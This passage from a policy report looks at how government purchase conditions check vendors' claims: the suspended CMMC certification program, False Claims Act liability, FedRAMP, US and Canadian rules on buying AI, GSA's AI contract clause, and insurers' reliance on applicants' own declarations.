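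One case doesn't show how common such scores are. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys in which contractors' confidence in their compliance exceeded their ability to prove it. Both surveys came from companies that sell compliance products or services.

### Outside certification and its suspension

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to replace many of these self-assessments with outside checks. It has three levels.

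| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic information about the contract | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | For most contractors, a private assessor every three years; for a few, the contractor itself |
| 3 | Information that the most capable foreign hackers would want | 134 | The private assessor, then government assessors |

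The contractor chooses and pays the private assessor, which must hold authorization from a nonprofit called the Cyber AB.

Congress called for the program in 2019, but the rule that put it into defense contracts did not appear in the Federal Register (2025) until September 2025. Phase I, which required self-assessments, began that November. Phase II would have brought in the private assessors on November 10, 2026.

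On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended CMMC Phase II. The Department of War's official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), attributes the decision to "prohibitive compliance costs" and states that the program was driving innovative companies out of defense work. According to Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, an accompanying memo directed officials to remove the outside assessments from both new and existing contracts.

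Cost estimates vary widely. The legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration put the cost of outside certification at up to $593,800 for a small firm. A firm with a 10% profit margin would need about $2 million a year in defense sales to recover that over the certificate's three-year life. The Pentagon's 2024 estimate was about $105,000 over three years, but it left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because contractors already had to meet them.

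That omission probably explains much of the gap. A company that has to rebuild its network before an assessor visits will see the rebuilding as a cost of certification. But it had promised to have that security in place years earlier, and the promise still applied while the assessments were suspended.

The shortage of assessors was a more serious problem. The Pentagon expected about 76,600 companies to need an outside Level 2 certificate. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported in May that there were around 100 third-party assessors and that experts thought the program needed thousands. Even with the work spread evenly over three years, each of the 100 would have had to certify about 255 companies a year, or about one every working day. The inspector general had also found weaknesses in how the program authorized its assessors.

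Contractors mostly welcomed the pause. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), whose members sold the government more than $170 billion of goods and services in fiscal year 2025, supported it. More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to a Pentagon request for comments also supported it, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). The request was not a survey, and the people who replied were largely those who would have had to pay.

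The Cyber AB defended the program's private, market-based approach as "the converse of bureaucracy", though it supported changes that would cut unnecessary cost and duplicate paperwork. It accredits assessors, so it has an interest in keeping them. The inspector general's audits are better evidence that contractors' own assurances were not enough. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who helped design the program, argued against loosening the standard.

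Kirsten Davies, the current chief information officer, told a conference that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment describes a single moment and threats change constantly. This is a fair criticism of a certificate that lasts three years, but it also applies to self-assessments, which have the further weakness that the assessor works for the company.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's reform task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in late October. Phase II of CMMC did not begin in November as planned. In the meantime, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and a limited number of assessments by government staff.

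A purchase condition is quick to introduce, but later officials can drop it just as quickly. Officials ended the outside check with an announcement and a memo, before most contractors had undergone it. Illinois, by contrast, would need a vote of its legislature to cancel its AI audits.

### Liability for false statements

A contractor that scores itself still takes a legal risk if it lies. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't protect itself by choosing not to check whether its claims are true.

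The act also lets an employee sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. A whistleblower brought the MORSECORP case. An engineer who knows that the company's score is false may be better placed than any auditor to expose it, and an honest vendor pays nothing for this check.

Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* advises contractors that the suspension does not reduce their legal risk from false cybersecurity claims and may increase it, because self-assessment is now the main form of verification. The Justice Department has run an initiative on such claims since 2021.

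But liability applies only after a false statement has been made, and only if someone comes forward. It also works best when the statement is precise enough to be proved false. Lawyers could compare MORSECORP's score of 104 with the consultant's −142. They could make a similar comparison if the hiring-tool vendor told a federal agency that its tool's impact ratio for women was 0.9 when its own records showed 0.6. They could do much less with a claim as vague as "our model is safe".

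An agency that puts safety requirements in its contracts and then ignores violations may lose the ability to sue over them. In 2016, the Supreme Court held that a false statement must be material to the government's decision to pay. If officials knew that a vendor had broken a condition and paid anyway, a court will treat that as strong evidence that the condition wasn't material.

### Cloud services and FedRAMP

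The government's most established outside check on software is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011. It covers cloud services, meaning software that runs on the vendor's computers instead of the agency's.

Under the traditional process, the vendor describes in writing how it meets each security requirement (there are more than 300 at the middle level) and hires an accredited assessor. The assessor reads the documents, interviews staff, scans the system for known flaws and tries to break in, then writes a report. An official at a federal agency reads the report and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse this work. After that, the vendor scans its system every month, and an assessor returns every year.

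The vendor pays the assessor, which creates the conflict of interest found in most AI audit rules. But under FedRAMP, officials whose own data is at stake review the assessor's report and make the final decision, so a lenient report doesn't guarantee approval. Under CMMC, the private assessor itself issues the Level 2 certificate.

Vendors complained mainly about time and money. Authorization often took more than a year and could cost well over $1 million. A vendor also usually needed an agency to sponsor it. A small company could get stuck, because agencies didn't want to buy an unauthorized product and the company couldn't get authorization without a sponsor.

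Agencies also broke the rule by using cloud services that lacked FedRAMP authorization, so vendors could sell to the government without it. GAO reported in 2019 that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed sometimes did this, and one of them used 90 such services.

In March 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. It replaces much of the written description with automated checks that run continuously, and it lets vendors apply without a sponsor. GSA aims to cut the wait from months or years to weeks. Outside assessors are still involved, but they spend less of their time reading documents.

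Only part of this would carry over to AI. Software can check every hour whether a database is encrypted, but it can't easily check whether managers overruled a safety team. FedRAMP also examines a service's security, not what its AI does, so a hiring tool could be authorized and still reject qualified women.

### What federal buyers ask of AI vendors

Current US policy on buying AI starts with two memos that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. They replaced the previous administration's memos on the subject, as the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) explains.

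Neither of the two April memos, M-25-21 and M-25-22, requires a third-party audit. M-25-21 covers "high-impact" uses of AI, including decisions about whom the government hires. An agency must test an AI tool for these uses and write an impact assessment before using it. Someone who did not work on the project must review the assessment, but the reviewer can work for the same agency. M-25-22 covers contracts. It is meant to keep vendors from training on government data without permission and agencies from becoming dependent on one supplier.

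In December 2025, OMB added rules for large language models. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often includes the developer's own test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

An agency may ask for more, such as the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, but it should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The vendor supplies all of this information itself, so an agency can buy a model that no one outside the vendor has tested.

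The memo gives these documents some legal force. Agencies should label the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", mainly so that they can cancel a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a problem. That wording should also make a False Claims Act case easier. But the rules cover only language models, as Lawfare points out, so hospital-style tools that produce a simple score mostly fall outside them. The rules also expire in December 2027 unless OMB renews them.

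GSA went further in a proposed contract clause for language models that handle government data. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the June 2026 draft, which would let the government test a vendor's model at any time, without warning, using benchmarks it had not shown the vendor. Vendors would have to report security incidents within 72 hours and keep a record of how the model got from input to output.

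Those surprise tests check the vendor's claims, and they resemble the unannounced rechecks that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. But the government is testing as a customer, so this is a second-party audit. Other buyers would learn nothing from it unless the government published the results.

GSA issued the clause on October 1 as a temporary departure from its normal rules, ahead of formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause took effect on October 19 with some changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

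In Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act, Congress also told the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI contractors. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* compares this section with the cybersecurity program. The Pentagon must weigh the benefits of any new requirement against how much it could slow AI development, and the act sets no deadline for putting the requirements into effect.

The White House has persuaded six developers to promise to hire external auditors by December 31. None of the three OMB memos requires agencies to ask for an auditor's report before buying a model, though adding that requirement would cost the government very little.

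### Canada's outside reviewers

Canada comes closer to requiring an outside check. Since April 2020, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments that use software to make or help make administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit. The department answers a questionnaire that places the system on one of four impact levels. For systems at the second level or higher, the department must get an expert review and publish at least a summary of it.

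The reviewer can be an academic, a researcher at a nonprofit, a specialist firm or an expert from another part of government. If a vendor owns the software, the department must also keep the right to test it and to let outside parties audit it. A vendor that won't accept these terms can't properly sell its software for that purpose.

The requirement is modest because the department chooses the reviewer, who may be another public employee, and the directive sets no pass mark. But unlike the US memos, it settles the auditor's access before the government signs the contract, so an agency that discovers a problem later doesn't have to negotiate access with a vendor it has already paid.

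### Where purchase conditions fail

Almost every purchase condition has exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the rules for high-impact AI if following them would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The CMMC rule exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf products. A similar exemption for AI would exempt a great many purchases, since agencies often buy the same chatbots as everyone else.

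Refusing to buy is also harder when there are few alternatives. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read messages from senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. A federal review board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and the break-in preventable. Agencies kept using Microsoft because replacing a whole department's email system takes years. Similarly, an agency that builds its work around one frontier model will probably keep using it after a bad audit.

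Some vendors can afford to lose the government's business. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million. Even if all of that had come in one year, it would have been only 1.4% of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $14 billion a year. The administration also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defense contractors.

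That dispute was over how the government could use the models, and it shows that a buyer can set conditions for purposes other than audits. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* dates GSA's first draft clause, from March, to the aftermath of the break. As Pullin and colleagues describe it, the draft would have let the government use a model for "any lawful" purpose and barred the model from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. A vendor might have had to weaken its safeguards to win a contract. GSA dropped both terms in June.

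The June draft still requires vendors to ensure that their models are truthful and do not favor "ideological dogma", a political condition that comes from a presidential order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to the draft, including to these principles. Secret tests work well for measuring something definite, such as whether a model leaks data, but a standard as vague as "dogma" lets officials use them to fail any vendor they dislike.

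And no federal contract will ever require an audit of a hiring-tool vendor that sells only to private hospitals.

### When private buyers and insurers follow

Private buyers sometimes adopt a government condition, which extends its reach. They are most likely to do so when the vendor already has the certificate, since asking for it is easy, and when the certificate concerns a risk they would bear themselves. For example, a bank that stores customer records with a cloud company has good reason to care about the security that FedRAMP checks.

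Large defense contractors have similar reasons to ask their suppliers for CMMC certificates. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it. Some may be responding to customers, and others may expect the Pentagon to bring the requirement back. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells these assessments, so its respondents may be more interested in certification than most contractors.

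Insurers mostly rely on what applicants declare about themselves, and can seek to cancel a policy if a declaration is false. After heavy losses from ransomware, many began asking applicants whether they used multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. International Control Services, an electronics company, said it did and then suffered an attack. In 2022, its insurer, Travelers, sued to cancel the policy, alleging that the answer was false, and the company agreed to give the policy up. An insurer could do the same to a vendor that makes a false statement about an AI audit, and could offer lower premiums to vendors that are audited.

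Neither customers nor insurers have much reason to ask about harm to strangers. A bank that uses a frontier model wants to know whether the model will leak the bank's data. It would lose little if someone else used the same model to attack a water company, and its insurer wouldn't pay for that attack. Private buyers are therefore unlikely to demand audits for such risks, even if many governments set an example.

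If a private hospital copied Washington's current rules for AI, it would have no audit certificate to ask vendors for. It could still ask a hiring-tool vendor for impact ratios calculated by an independent auditor, and write into the contract that a false answer ends the agreement.
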